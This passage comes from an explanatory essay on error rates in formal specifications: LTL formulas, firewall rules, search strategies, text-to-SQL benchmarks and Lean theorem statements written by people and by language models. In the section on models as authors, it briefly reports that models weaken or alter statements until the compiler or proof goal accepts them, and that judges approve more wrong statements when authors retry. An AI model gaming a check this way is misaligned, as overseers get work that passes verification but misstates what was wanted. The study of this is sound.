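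Even the simplest formulas can be wrong and still look right. Suppose a safety system should not start without cause. The analysts can write this as G(actuation implies criterion), which lets the system act only while the criterion is true. They can also write G(actuation implies O criterion), where O means "now or at some point in the past". This version lets the system act on a criterion that was true last week but no longer is. Each version is a sensible requirement for some system, so a reader cannot tell from the formula alone whether the O belongs there.

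Another 41 properties, or 3.8%, begin with an assumption, in the form G(p) implies followed by the actual requirement. According to Pakonen and colleagues, analysts use this form to filter out irrelevant runs, to look for a different counterexample, or to understand how the model behaves under certain conditions. It is suitable for exploring a design but risky in an objective. Suppose that the robot's first formula became:

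G(sensors_work) implies G(not hazard)

If the sensors fail for a single moment, G(sensors_work) is false for the whole run, and the formula holds whatever the robot does. A run that enters a hazardous state on Monday still satisfies the formula if the sensors fail on Friday.

### The length outside the formulas

The letters p and q in these patterns stand for conditions that may be long themselves. The same is true of the words in the robot's formulas. Someone has to define "hazard" in terms of what the robot can measure, and the definition might be that the robot is moving at more than 0.3 metres per second within half a metre of a person, or is leaning by more than 15 degrees:

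hazard = (distance < 0.5 and speed > 0.3) or tilt > 15

This has eleven symbols, more than the two formulas together. A definition of "deliver" might say that the robot is within a metre of the right door and that the parcel is no longer on its tray:

deliver = door_distance < 1 and not parcel_on_tray

With these six symbols, the specification has grown from 8 symbols to 25. At 4% per symbol, the chance of at least one error rises from 28% to 64%, and "request" is still undefined. The definition of "deliver" also contains a mistake unrelated to temporal logic. A robot that drives to the door with an empty tray satisfies it, so the robot can meet every request without carrying a parcel.

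In nuclear control systems, Pakonen and colleagues explain, a measurement may fluctuate around its alarm limit, and a switch may flicker. Engineers therefore often add a delay, so that the system reacts only after a signal has been active for some time. Other delays hold a command long enough for a valve or motor to respond. An analyst who writes "pressure is high" in a formula has to decide whether this refers to the raw measurement or the delayed signal. The two differ briefly on every alarm, so a rule about what must be true at the same moment can be right for one and wrong for the other.

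The VTT analysts also depended on definitions in a library. Control engineers build programs from function blocks, ready-made components such as timers and switches. The vendors did not show how their blocks worked inside, so VTT specified each block's behaviour by hand. The models also simplified time, continuous measurements and complicated arithmetic. If the model of a timer is wrong, a faulty design can pass the check even though the formula is correct.

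Firewalls, which decide what traffic may enter or leave a computer network, illustrate how many definitions a set of rules can depend on. *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (Wool, 2009) examined 54 rule sets for Check Point FireWall-1, a widely used product. The median rule set had 79 rules, while the median number of network objects was 572. An object is a machine, a range of addresses or a group of these, which the rules refer to by name. A rule that admits web traffic to "web servers" is correct only if the list of machines under that name is correct. Counting only the rules would miss most of what the administrators had to write.

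This additional length weakens the argument from brevity, but some specifications are still shorter than a large spreadsheet. Engineers can reuse definitions, and a library that many projects have tested may have very few errors left. Some definitions are also harder to write than others. Copying an address into a list is mechanical work, for which Panko gives an error rate of a few tenths of a percent, but deciding what counts as a delivery takes more thought than writing most spreadsheet cells.

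### Search strategies in medical research

People in other fields write short declarative rules every day, and auditors have counted the errors in some of them. A systematic review, which gathers all the research on a medical question, begins with a search of a database such as MEDLINE. The search strategy is a logical formula that states which articles to retrieve. It joins synonyms with OR and different concepts with AND, as in:

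(hypertension OR high blood pressure) AND exercise

Sampson and McGowan (2006), in *Errors in search strategies were identified by type and frequency*, assessed 63 search strategies from reviews by the Cochrane Collaboration, which is known for its rigorous methods. Two librarians checked each strategy for 11 kinds of error. At least one error appeared in 90.5% of the strategies, and the median was two. In 82.5%, an error could have caused the search to miss relevant articles.

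A later audit of a different sample gave similar results. Salvador-Oliván, Marco-Cuenca and Arquero-Avilés (2019), in *Errors in search strategies used in systematic reviews and their effects*, examined 137 strategies for PubMed, the free version of MEDLINE, and found errors in 92.7%. This figure counts redundant terms as errors, although they do not change what the search finds, and a 2020 comment in the same journal objected to counting them. The better figure for comparison is 78.1%, the share of strategies with an error that could make the search miss articles.

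In the later audit, errors with logical operators were much rarer than missing terms. Only 1.5% of the strategies misused AND or OR, and 5.1% lacked a necessary parenthesis, while 54% left out synonyms and about half left out variants of a word, such as plurals. Sampson and McGowan found errors with logical operators in 19% of the strategies they examined, but they used another version of the database and a somewhat different list of errors. Missing terms were again more common, with 44% of the strategies lacking a relevant heading from the database's official vocabulary.

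A missing synonym is the same sort of mistake as a definition of "hazard" that leaves out stairs, because the logic is correct but the list of cases is incomplete. Error rates per element don't capture this well, since the missing element is not among those the author wrote. Neither audit reports the length of the strategies, but the 78.1% would match Panko's 1% to 5% per element if a strategy had between about 30 and 150 elements, which is plausible for long lists of synonyms.

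It is mostly unknown whether specialists wrote these searches. Zhang, Sampson and McGowan (2006), in *Reporting of the Role of the Expert Searcher in Cochrane Reviews*, checked this for the 105 Cochrane reviews from which the earlier sample came. Only three reported that a librarian had done the search. In 44 the review authors did the search themselves, and 37 did not report who did it. Health professionals write most Cochrane reviews, so the typical author was probably an expert on the subject rather than on searching. Salvador-Oliván and colleagues did not examine the qualifications of the people who wrote the searches they studied.

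### Firewall rules

Firewall rules are closer to safety specifications, because they state which events a system may allow. Wool examined 84 rule sets, 54 for Check Point firewalls and 30 for a Cisco product. All came from companies that used a commercial firewall analysis program between 2003 and 2005. Wool checked them for 36 kinds of error, each a violation of established guidelines. In 42% of the firewalls, outsiders could reach Microsoft file-sharing services, which several internet worms had used to spread. More than 60% had a rule that let some machines send any kind of traffic to any destination.

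Most of these rules are too weak, some because of an omission. The port number in a Cisco rule specifies the kind of service the rule applies to. If an administrator leaves it out, the firewall applies the rule to all ports. As with a missing G, the rule remains valid but permits far more than its author meant.

Wool also tested directly whether shorter rule sets have fewer errors. The measure of size, which Wool calls firewall complexity, multiplies the number of rules by the number of network connections on the firewall and adds the number of objects. For Cisco firewalls, it is the number of lines in the configuration file minus 50. A line fitted to the data gives:

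number of errors ≈ 8 × log₁₀(complexity) − 10

This line predicts 6 errors at a complexity of 100, 14 at 1,000 and 22 at 10,000. Smaller rule sets had fewer errors, but a 99% reduction in complexity, from 10,000 to 100, removes only 73% of the predicted errors. The line reaches zero at a complexity of about 18, enough for only a handful of rules and objects. The decline is slow partly because Wool counted each kind of error once per firewall, however many rules contained it, so a large rule set with the same mistake in 50 places has the same error count as one where it appears once.

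Professional network administrators wrote the rules, but Wool had no information about their training. The companies had bought firewall-auditing software, in some cases because they felt unable to manage the rules without it, so the sample is probably worse than average. On the other hand, Wool did not know what each company wanted its firewall to do, so the audit could find only rules that are bad almost anywhere, not those that failed to express a company's own policy.

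### Database queries

SQL, the standard language for querying databases, is also declarative. A query describes the data someone wants, and the database software determines how to find them. To test software that translates English into SQL, researchers use collections of English questions, each paired with a reference query. Writing a reference query is very similar to translating English into LTL, and the people who write them have good reason to get them right.

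Text-to-SQL examples, which pair a question with a declarative database query, often contain errors even after review. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) audited two widely used collections of these examples. An AI agent flagged suspicious examples, and SQL experts then checked each one. They found errors in 52.8% of 498 examples from BIRD and in 62.8% of 121 examples from Spider 2.0-Snow, which has longer queries. These errors remained after earlier checks. BIRD had used independent annotators followed by expert review, and the Spider team had corrected 45% of its examples in one round of checks and 5% in another.

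The totals include ambiguous questions and wrong background information, which are not mistakes in the query. In a separate random sample of 100 BIRD examples, Jin and colleagues had to correct 48, and in 41 of those they had to change the SQL itself. So about 40% of the reference queries were wrong, somewhat above the 28% error rate for the researchers who wrote LTL formulas.

As with spreadsheets, the measured error rate depends on how thoroughly the auditors check. *MCI-SQL* (2026), by a different team, corrected 412 of the 1,534 examples in the full BIRD development set, or about 27%, compared with 48% in the random sample from the same set. The most frequent correction changed only the SQL. For the original Spider collection, an incidental check in *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-To-SQL Systems* found errors in at least 0.7% of the examples, but this is not an estimate of the true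 rate.

The causes of the errors support the point about hidden length. In both of the collections that Jin and colleagues audited, 58% of the faulty examples contained a query based on a misunderstanding of the database. For example, one database lists schools and school districts in the same table and distinguishes them with a column called "rtype". The documentation labelled this column as not useful, so the annotators ignored it, and their queries about schools also covered districts. A reviewer who compared only the question and the query would have found nothing wrong. A reviewer could see a mismatch without opening the database in 29% of the faulty BIRD examples and 49% of the faulty Spider 2.0-Snow examples.

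Students do much worse. In *SQLRepair* (2021), 52 students submitted 2,420 queries, and 216 (9%) were correct. *Learning SQL from within* (2024) cites a larger analysis in which 54% of student attempts had syntax errors and another 40% returned wrong results, leaving 6% correct. In both cases, about 87% of the queries that the database would accept were wrong. Like the Alloy4Fun totals, these figures count every submission, so they are weak evidence of how often first attempts are wrong.

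Spider 2.0-Snow is the only collection here with both an error rate and a query length. Its reference queries average 161.8 tokens (words or symbols separated by spaces). Even if every faulty example is blamed on its query, an error rate of 62.8% per example corresponds to about 0.6% per token. That is below Panko's range for work that needs thought and only slightly above his rate for typing. So although more than half of the examples were wrong, the people who wrote and checked the queries were very accurate by the standard of spreadsheets.

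## Whether specialist authors, expert review and language models lower the rate

Most of the high error rates for logical formulas come from students, or from people who wrote a formula once without review. Specialists would probably write the specification of an important AI system, and others would check it. Mathematicians already work this way when they state theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and some of them have counted their mistakes.

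### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof. A small program called the kernel checks every step of the proof, and if it accepts the proof, the statement is true. But the kernel has no access to the English sentence that the statement translates, so people have to judge whether the statement is faithful, meaning that it has the same meaning as the sentence. Similarly, a machine can check whether a run satisfies the robot's formulas, but not whether they are the right formulas.

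*Formal Conjectures* (2026), by a team from Google DeepMind, Imperial College London and other institutions, describes a large collection of Lean statements and some of the mistakes in it. One mistake requires only school algebra to understand. An author wanted to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 3x² + 5x + 7. In words, the Lean definition was:

for every natural number i, the coefficient of xⁱ is odd

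In Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and all coefficients above its highest power are zero. The coefficient of x³ in 3x² + 5x + 7 is therefore 0, which is even. Every polynomial has such zero coefficients, so none satisfies the definition. A theorem that begins "every polynomial with odd coefficients" would hold vacuously, and the kernel would accept a very short proof of it. The corrected definition covers only values of i up to the polynomial's degree.

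Many errors in Lean arise in this way, because a Lean function must return a value even where mathematicians leave it undefined. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives three examples: 2/0 is 0, the square root of −1 is 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers. If an engineer used natural numbers to specify that a robot's remaining time, the deadline minus the time elapsed, must never be negative, the robot would satisfy the rule however late it was.

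### Error counts from a reviewed collection

Of the 7,559 statements in the Formal Conjectures collection, 1,642 are open problems, 2,923 are solved problems, and the rest are textbook results and small supporting facts. Faithfulness matters because people use the statements to confirm new results. When OpenAI proved in 2026 that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time, its Lean proof used the collection's statement of the problem almost unchanged. If that statement had been unfaithful, Lean's kernel would have verified a proof of a different claim.

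Every contribution must pass review by people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics. Several Mathlib maintainers and other outside experts also audited the initial set before its first release in May 2025. Contributors who introduce a definition are encouraged to add tests, which are simple facts that should be provable if the definition is right. The collection has 2,144 such tests.

The team has nevertheless corrected 291 unfaithful statements:

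| Kind of error | Corrections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong content, such as a wrong quantifier or a missing condition | 140 | 48% |
| Misunderstanding of how Lean treats numbers, types or operations | 103 | 35% |
| Convention that the source took for granted | 23 | 8% |
| Change or misprint as the problem passed through the literature | 15 | 5% |
| Misread syntax, such as a misplaced bracket | 9 | 3% |
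| Mathematical error in the source | 1 | 0.3% |

In 252 of the 291 cases the informal source was accurate and explicit, so the error came from the translation. The other 39 came from sources that were incomplete or wrong. The second row of the table is partly specific to Lean, since LTL has no subtraction and no large library with its own conventions. But the largest group, wrong content, includes mistakes that are possible in any logic.

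Dividing 291 by 7,559 gives 3.8%, almost exactly Panko's average for spreadsheet cells, but the match is a coincidence because this figure is not an error rate. The 291 errors are only those that someone noticed, and they accumulated over the life of the collection, while 7,559 is its present size. Some statements also needed more than one correction. One of the team's examples comes from an internal draft, so the count may also mix errors from before and after review.

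An audit of 100 statements gives a better figure. The team sampled them from everything except the open problems and later found 14 to be unfaithful. Seven differed only slightly from the original and were at least as hard to prove, four were impossible to prove as stated, and three claimed less than the original. At most two of those three had a trivial shortcut to a proof. Statements that claim too little may be rare here because automated provers regularly attempt the whole collection, and the team rechecks a statement when its proof is surprisingly easy.

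The team calls 14% a lower bound because it counted errors found through known corrections and further checks by people and language models, all of which can miss some. Sampling error alone would allow a rate between about 8% and 22%. Only 50 of the 100 statements were research problems; 43 were tests or basic facts about definitions, and seven came from textbooks. Tests are simple, and 98% of those in the collection have a proof, so the errors were probably concentrated in the research problems. If all 14 unfaithful statements were research problems, the error rate for research problems was 28%, the same as for the researchers who wrote LTL without review.

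Lean statements are longer than those LTL formulas, however. One that the team prints in full, a conjecture in geometry, has about 25 elements (names, numbers and symbols). If this length is typical, an error rate of 14% per statement is about 0.6% per element, and 28% is about 1.3%. The LTL researchers' rate was about 4% per symbol, so specialist authors and expert review together may lower the rate per element by a factor of three to seven. This estimate is rough because a Lean name and an LTL operator are different units, and nobody recorded how many of the statements were wrong before review. Both Lean rates are also well above the 0.1% to 0.3% of lines that Panko gives for tested code.

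An unfaithful statement does not always cause trouble. The collection's version of one problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős mistakenly included an extra assumption. The AI system Aristotle proved the statement without using that assumption, so the proof also settled the intended problem.

### Collections with less review

miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems in both English and Lean, was for several years the standard test of AI systems that prove theorems. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, checked every problem by hand. They found discrepancies between the English and Lean versions of more than half of the problems and corrected over 300 Lean statements.

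This figure includes many Lean statements that were easier than the original problems. Some already contained the answer that a contestant has to find, and others covered only non-negative numbers where the original covered all real numbers. Sixteen problems, or 3.3%, were impossible to prove as stated. The error rate for miniF2F is therefore 3.3% if only impossible statements count as wrong, and more than 60% if easier ones count too. Making a problem easier is a mild fault in a mathematics test, but the equivalent in an AI objective is a specification that is too weak, which may be the more serious error.

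The simplifications had a large effect on measured performance. Ospanov and colleagues gave the English problems to an AI translator and passed its Lean statements to a prover. The best combination solved 77.5% of the test problems when every accepted proof counted, but only 49.2% when proofs of greatly simplified problems were excluded. After the corrections, the stricter score rose to 69.7%. Researchers had used miniF2F for about three years by then, and the most recent earlier repair had dealt with only five unprovable statements. Heavy use by experts did not expose most of the errors, because nobody had a reason to check an easier problem that a prover had solved.

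ProofNet, a set of 371 undergraduate exercises, has a similar record. *SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a later version in an experiment and excluded 31% of the problems because earlier work had found faults in their reference statements.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for errors on a larger scale. They wrote programs that search Lean statements for common hazards and ran them on 13 versions of five benchmarks, including miniF2F and ProofNet. These contained about 10,000 problems in total, and the programs produced 4,833 findings. One program, for example, reports every division where it cannot prove that the divisor is nonzero.

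The 4,833 findings are warnings, and dividing them by 10,000 would give a meaningless rate. Several of the 13 versions are copies or adaptations of the same benchmark, so a single fault can appear many times. A warning can also be a false alarm, if the statement rules out the hazard in a way that the program does not recognize. The programs can also miss faults, because they cannot tell whether a condition in the English text is missing from the statement. About 400 findings are certain, because a program found a counterexample, a contradiction among the assumptions or an improper axiom, but these also include duplicates.

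One contradiction of this kind was in a problem from the CombiBench benchmark about the smallest period of a repeating sequence. The Lean statement required that no number smaller than N be a period, but under the Lean definition 0 is a period of every sequence. No positive N could meet the condition, so any conclusion could be proved from it. As with the odd coefficients, the author had the right idea but overlooked a trivial case.

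### How far experts agree

The value of expert review depends on whether experts can recognize an unfaithful statement. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had three people independently judge machine translations of university mathematics into Lean, without knowing the results of automatic checks. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of a random sample of 59 statements, but on only 70% to 75% of 69 translations that a language model had rejected.

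The three reviewers gave one Lean translation 10, 5 and 2 points out of 10, and the case shows why reasonable people disagree. The textbook states that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses, but leaves unstated that the matrices are invertible. The translation matches the textbook almost word for word. However, Mathlib defines the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse as the zero matrix, so the set that contains only the zero matrix meets both conditions without containing the identity.

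A majority of reviewers can also be wrong. Of the 69 rejected translations, the majority judged 12 faithful. Later checks in Lean showed that at least two of these were unfaithful. One was missing the condition a ≤ b, without which the statement is false.

Experts can also err in the other direction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the vector space's finite dimension as essential to a ProofNet exercise whose Lean version omits that condition, but the theorem is true for every vector space, because every subspace has a complement. The Lean statement is more general than the exercise but still true. Whether it counts as an error depends on whether a faithful statement must express the same theorem or can express a stronger one.

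All of this is compatible with Panko's estimate that a team of inspectors catches 60% to 80% of the errors in code. Inspectors of Lean code can reach higher rates if they also prove small test statements, which people who only read a formula cannot do.

### Language models as authors

People increasingly use language models to write the first draft. According to *Formal Conjectures*, contributors wrote the early statements by hand, but most recent submissions involve AI tools. A draft must compile, because Lean rejects statements that break its syntax and typing rules, and it must also be faithful to the intended meaning. The share of drafts that compile can be much higher than the share that are faithful.

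Zhang and colleagues gave several systems 227 statements from four textbooks to translate. A translation counted as accepted if it compiled and language models acting as judges gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. People, or a more careful review by two newer models, then examined the rejected translations to find out which were really wrong:

| Author | Compiled | Accepted | Confirmed errors, as a share of what compiled |
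|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 24% | 20% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 with tools | 87% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94% | 83% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96% | 83% | 1.4% |

The tools let GPT-5.2 search Mathlib and read the compiler's error messages. With them, it produced almost three times as many faithful translations, but also a higher proportion of unfaithful ones. Averaged across all combinations of tools, access to the compiler raised the share of translations that compiled by 49 percentage points, but nearly half of that gain consisted of translations that the judges rejected. The model produced an accepted translation in 83% of runs with one or two steps, but in only 12% of runs with 19 to 24 steps. Hard statements need more steps, which explains part of the difference. But a model that keeps changing a statement until the compiler accepts it can also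 lose the statement's meaning. In one case, the model replaced a condition about every loop in a region with a condition that always holds.

The two newer models did far better. Their confirmed error rates are lower bounds, since nobody examined the accepted translations. If the judge and the reviewers missed these models' errors about as often as they missed earlier ones, the true rates are roughly 0.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 1.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. These estimates rest on one and three confirmed errors, respectively. The textbooks are also public, so their statements may have been in the models' training data, and Claude Opus 5.5 helped review its own work. Even so, one or two wrong statements per hundred is much better than any rate measured for people who write logic. Anyone writing a specification now can use these models or better ones.

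Longer statements are a different matter. Han and colleagues tested 178 problems at postgraduate and research level, and the systems had to supply a proof as well as a statement. To judge the results, they divided each intended theorem T into several consequences, S₁ to Sₙ, which together are equivalent to T. Lean then made two checks on the model's statement M:

- M implies each of S₁ to Sₙ. If it does not, M may claim too little.
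- S₁ to Sₙ together imply M. If they do not, M may claim too much.

If both checks succeed, M and T are equivalent. The method gave the same verdict as two mathematicians in 98.8% of cases and never accepted a translation that they rejected.

The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 with a set of Lean tools, produced a statement and proof that compiled for 110 of the 178 problems (61.8%), but only 20 of them (11.2% of all problems) stated the intended theorem. Another 20 passed only the second check, which means they claimed too little, five passed only the first, and 65 passed neither. One reason so many were wrong may be that the system had to prove whatever it stated, so an easier statement brought it closer to a finished answer.

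On the shorter ProofNet statements, where models did not have to supply a proof, the share that compiled and the share that were faithful differed by 2.1 percentage points on average across 16 models. For Claude Opus 4.6, 96.5% compiled and 90.6% were faithful. Part of the difference from the harder problems is length, as their reference statements have about 1.6 times as many lines. They also need an average of 4.5 additional definitions per problem, compared with none in ProofNet. A translator of the harder problems therefore has to define terms as well as write the statement, just as someone specifying the robot's objective has to define "hazard" and "deliver" as well as write G(not hazard).

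Better tools also help with such problems. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on theorems and proofs that have no published Lean version. Given four attempts at each, the coding agent Claude Code produced a semantically correct result for 41.9% of them, and for 79.8% when it used a specialized Lean assistant that Jana and colleagues built. The same assistant raised the figure for OpenAI's Codex from 34.1% to 62.4%. The failures include unfinished proofs, so the roughly 20% that Claude Code still failed is not the share of finished statements that were unfaithful.

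These measurements all concern Lean and apply only partly to temporal logic. An LTL formula of eight symbols is closer in length to a ProofNet exercise than to a research theorem, and LTL has few of the conventions that cause trouble in Lean. So current models probably make few mistakes when they translate one clear sentence into LTL. But the definitions of the propositions resemble the additional definitions in the harder Lean problems, where the error rate was high.

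### Language models as reviewers

If one model writes the specification and another reviews it, the reviewer may miss errors because both models make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, an author that gets 2% of statements wrong and a reviewer that misses 10% of errors would leave 0.2% of statements wrong. If the reviewer shares half of the author's misconceptions and therefore misses 55% of its errors, 1.1% of statements remain wrong.

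Some evidence suggests that review by language models can lower the error rate. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 wrote the translations made with tools and was also one of the two judges. The judges rejected 54 translations that people confirmed to be wrong. An expert who examined 70 of the 131 accepted translations found three errors, which suggests about six in total. The judges therefore caught around 90% of the errors, even though GPT-5.2 was judging its own work. That is better than Panko's estimate for teams of code inspectors. The second judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, added almost nothing, because across all systems it accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. Zhang and colleagues warn that such agreement is not independent confirmation, because the errors of different language models are correlated.

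Model reviewers did much worse on harder material. Han and colleagues asked three models from different companies to judge the research-level translations three times each, and took the majority of the nine votes. Only 23.5% of the translations that this panel accepted were faithful, compared with 17.8% of all translations that compiled. The published figures imply that the panel accepted about 9% of the faithful translations and 7% of the unfaithful ones, so it could hardly tell them apart.

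A reviewer also becomes less reliable when an author can keep trying until it approves. Ospanov and colleagues tested this with Herald, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean, and an automated judge that came with it:

| Herald on the miniF2F test problems | Judge's verdict: correct | People's verdict: correct |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per problem | 50% | 55% |
| Up to 128 attempts per problem | 98% | 63% |

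With one attempt, the judge was slightly stricter than people. With 128 attempts, the score it gave almost doubled, while the score people gave rose by only seven points. Most of the additional attempts the judge accepted must have contained errors it missed. Herald and its judge are from an earlier generation of models, but any reviewer that consistently misses certain errors will approve more wrong statements if given enough candidates.

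As authors improve, reviewers face a further problem. Let e be the share of an author's statements that are wrong, m the share of wrong statements that the reviewer accepts, and f the share of correct statements that it rejects. Zhang and colleagues give the share of rejected statements that are really wrong as:

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

Suppose m and f are both 10%. If 30% of the author's statements are wrong, 79% of the rejections are justified. If only 1% are wrong, 8% of the rejections are justified. The results for the newer authors were close to the second case. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and the later review found an error in four of them. For nine pairs of translations of the same statement, GPT-5.2 accepted one and rejected the other, although Lean proved the two equivalent.

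False alarms do less harm than missed errors, but people who receive twelve false alarms for every real one may stop reading them carefully. Newer models make better reviewers. When Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed these 54 rejections, they matched people's verdicts about as well as people matched each other. They missed about one in six of the errors that a majority of people had found, but they could test a suspicion in Lean, which is how they found the missing condition a ≤ b. Shared errors therefore do not completely defeat a review by a model. They do the most damage when the reviewer only compares two texts and cannot otherwise test what the statement implies.

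### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Models now also write proofs about real software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that, in a joint project with a company called Theorem, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

Most of the content of the specifications existed before the project. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 programs from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software. A fuzz test runs software on many generated inputs and watches for crashes. The new proofs replace "no crash on the inputs tried" with "no crash on any input under 64 MB". Each program must also exit normally, without a memory error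 or a failed assertion. An assertion is a condition that a programmer has written into the code. The existing tests determined which parts of each library to examine, and the existing assertions supplied the conditions specific to that library. The rest of the property is the same for every program.

This arrangement avoids much of the risk in writing specifications, because experts can give one general rule far more attention than they could give 239 separate ones. The errors are not independent, however, because a mistake in the rule or in the underlying model of the processor and operating system may affect all 239 results. The rule is also weak by design. A program that reads its input, does nothing and exits satisfies it, so the proofs don't establish that a library computes the right result.

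*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case in which a language model wrote the specification of what a program should compute. An engineer at Anthropic asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize a software package in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a specification language that includes temporal logic. From a few short instructions, the model produced 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that verifies software, accept that the bugs were real but argue that such a run does not show that the code is correct. They also argue that the hard part of verification is now the specification rather than the proof. A model that derives the specification from the code can find places where the code contradicts itself, but it may copy a mistaken assumption from the code into the specification.

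In the most prominent formalization of 2026, Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. Jana and colleagues report that mathematicians supplied the statements it had to prove. Experts who reviewed the result found that Claude was good at repairing individual proofs but poor at designing definitions. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is short enough for a mathematician to check at a glance, and it uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. An objective for a robot that works among people depends on many more definitions, few of which already exist in a library.

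## Errors about what was wanted

An author can translate a sentence into logic without a single mistake and still give a robot the wrong objective, because the sentence itself may be wrong. Suppose that customers of the delivery service can cancel a request at any time before the parcel arrives, and that two engineers each write a delivery rule. The first engineer never thinks of cancellations and writes:

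G(request implies F deliver)

This formula means exactly what the engineer meant, that every request must lead to a delivery. It contains an intent error, because the robot now has to deliver parcels that customers no longer want. The second engineer does think of cancellations and writes:

G((request and not cancel) implies F deliver)

Under this formula, the robot may skip the delivery only if the customer cancels in the same state as the request. If the customer cancels one state later, the robot must still deliver. The engineer meant later cancellations to count too, so this is a formalization error. A correct formula would be G(request implies F(deliver or cancel)).

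If a customer requests a delivery on Monday and cancels it on Tuesday, both engineers' formulas still require the delivery. A reviewer can find the second engineer's mistake by comparing the formula with the sentence "deliver unless the customer cancels". The first engineer's formula matches its sentence, so finding that mistake requires knowing how the delivery service works.

### What the laboratory tasks leave out

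In the wall experiment and the LTL surveys, the experimenters decided what was wanted and already had the correct answers. Participants could not make intent errors, so anyone who applies the rates of 3.9% per cell or 28% per formula to a new specification leaves those errors out.

The LTL sentences were also unusually clear. Greenman and colleagues had reworded them after earlier rounds to remove ambiguity, and among the researchers and the students who thought aloud, they found only one answer that fitted another reasonable reading. Gordon re-examined the wrong answers from these two groups in *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic*.

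Even so, Gordon traced many mistakes to meaning that English leaves implicit. "The door will open when you approach" can refer to one occasion or every occasion, and listeners work out which from the context. "And" often means "and then". In LTL, the author has to write G for "every occasion" and X for "then". Confusions of this kind fitted 12 of the researchers' 15 wrong answers and 12 of the students' 25. Gordon classified the answers alone and in hindsight, and some may have been ordinary slips. But if the explanation is right, people who work from rougher sentences will make more of these mistakes, and it will be harder to tell whether the sentence or the translation was at fault.

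Outside the laboratory, someone first has to write the sentence. Rozier reports in *Specification* that NASA has trouble obtaining requirements precise enough to analyse. Some critical systems never get a formal set of requirements, and others get one only when testing begins. In one study of automated air traffic control, people spent over 100 hours preparing the specifications and the system model, while the automated checks took less than ten hours.

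The earlier equation for the chance of an error can include intent errors. Let q be the chance that a requirement misstates what was wanted, and r the number of requirements:

P = 1 − (1 − e)^n × (1 − q)^r

At an error rate of 3.9% per symbol, the eight symbols in the robot's specification give a 27% chance of at least one formalization error. If, for illustration, each of its two requirements also had a 10% chance of an intent error, P would be 41%. The equation also assumes that someone wrote down every requirement that matters, because a forgotten requirement adds nothing to n or r.

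### How much of this class audits catch

Some borrowed rates come from audits and inspections of working spreadsheets and programs rather than from laboratory experiments. Nobody fixed the right answer for these in advance, so they contain omissions and wrong models of the business. If auditors found such errors, their rates would already include intent errors.

By Panko's estimates, auditors find almost none of the errors in a spreadsheet's model of the business. Suppose a spreadsheet has two formula errors and two modeling errors per hundred cells, and auditors catch 50% of the formula errors and 5% of the modeling errors. They will report 1.1 errors per hundred cells, nearly all of them in formulas. Correcting for a 50% catch rate gives an estimate of 2.2 errors per hundred cells, but the spreadsheet has four.

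Wool had the same difficulty auditing firewalls without knowing the companies' policies. The auditors who found many omissions, such as the librarians who checked medical searches and the SQL experts who checked database queries, knew the subject or could open the database. Auditors catch intent errors only to the extent that they have an independent idea of what was wanted.

Estimates of where faults begin suggest that the missing class is large. Rozier cites an estimate that engineers introduce 70% of faults in the early design phases but find all except 3.5% later, during integration and testing. If a rate from coding covered only the other 30%, the total would be 3.3 times as high. That multiplier is probably too large for intent errors alone, because early design faults also include poor technical choices. The estimate also gives only shares of all faults, which are not enough to calculate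 a rate per requirement.

### Three levels of error in mathematics

The team behind *Formal Conjectures* recorded where each of its 291 corrected errors began. It distinguishes three levels:

| Level | State of the informal text | Corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Accurate and explicit | 252 |
| Underspecified | Accurate, but leaves out a detail | 23 |
| Source | Not what its author intended | 16 |

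One underspecified problem is whether two sufficiently large sets of whole numbers up to N must contain a pair, one from each set, whose sum is composite (a product of smaller numbers). N is implicitly large in the source, but an early Lean version included every N from 1 upwards. For N = 1, the only possible sum is 1 + 1 = 2, which is prime, so the answer was trivially no.

The published wording of Problem 728 in the collection of Paul Erdős's problems had an error. The problem asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where a! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to a. It also requires a + b to exceed n by at least a certain margin. The published wording set no upper limit on this excess, so setting a, b and n to the same large number solved the problem by making the two products identical. The corrected version limits the excess.

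Source errors are intent errors, and underspecified statements are borderline cases. Source errors make up 5.5% of the corrections, and the two levels together make up 13%. These figures cover only the errors that people noticed. The shares are probably higher for a robot's specification, because mathematicians had studied many of these problems for decades before anyone formalized them, whereas someone writing a new objective may produce the sentence and the formula in the same week. Source errors are also the hardest of the three for a Lean expert to fix without knowing the subject.

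### Erdős Problem 978

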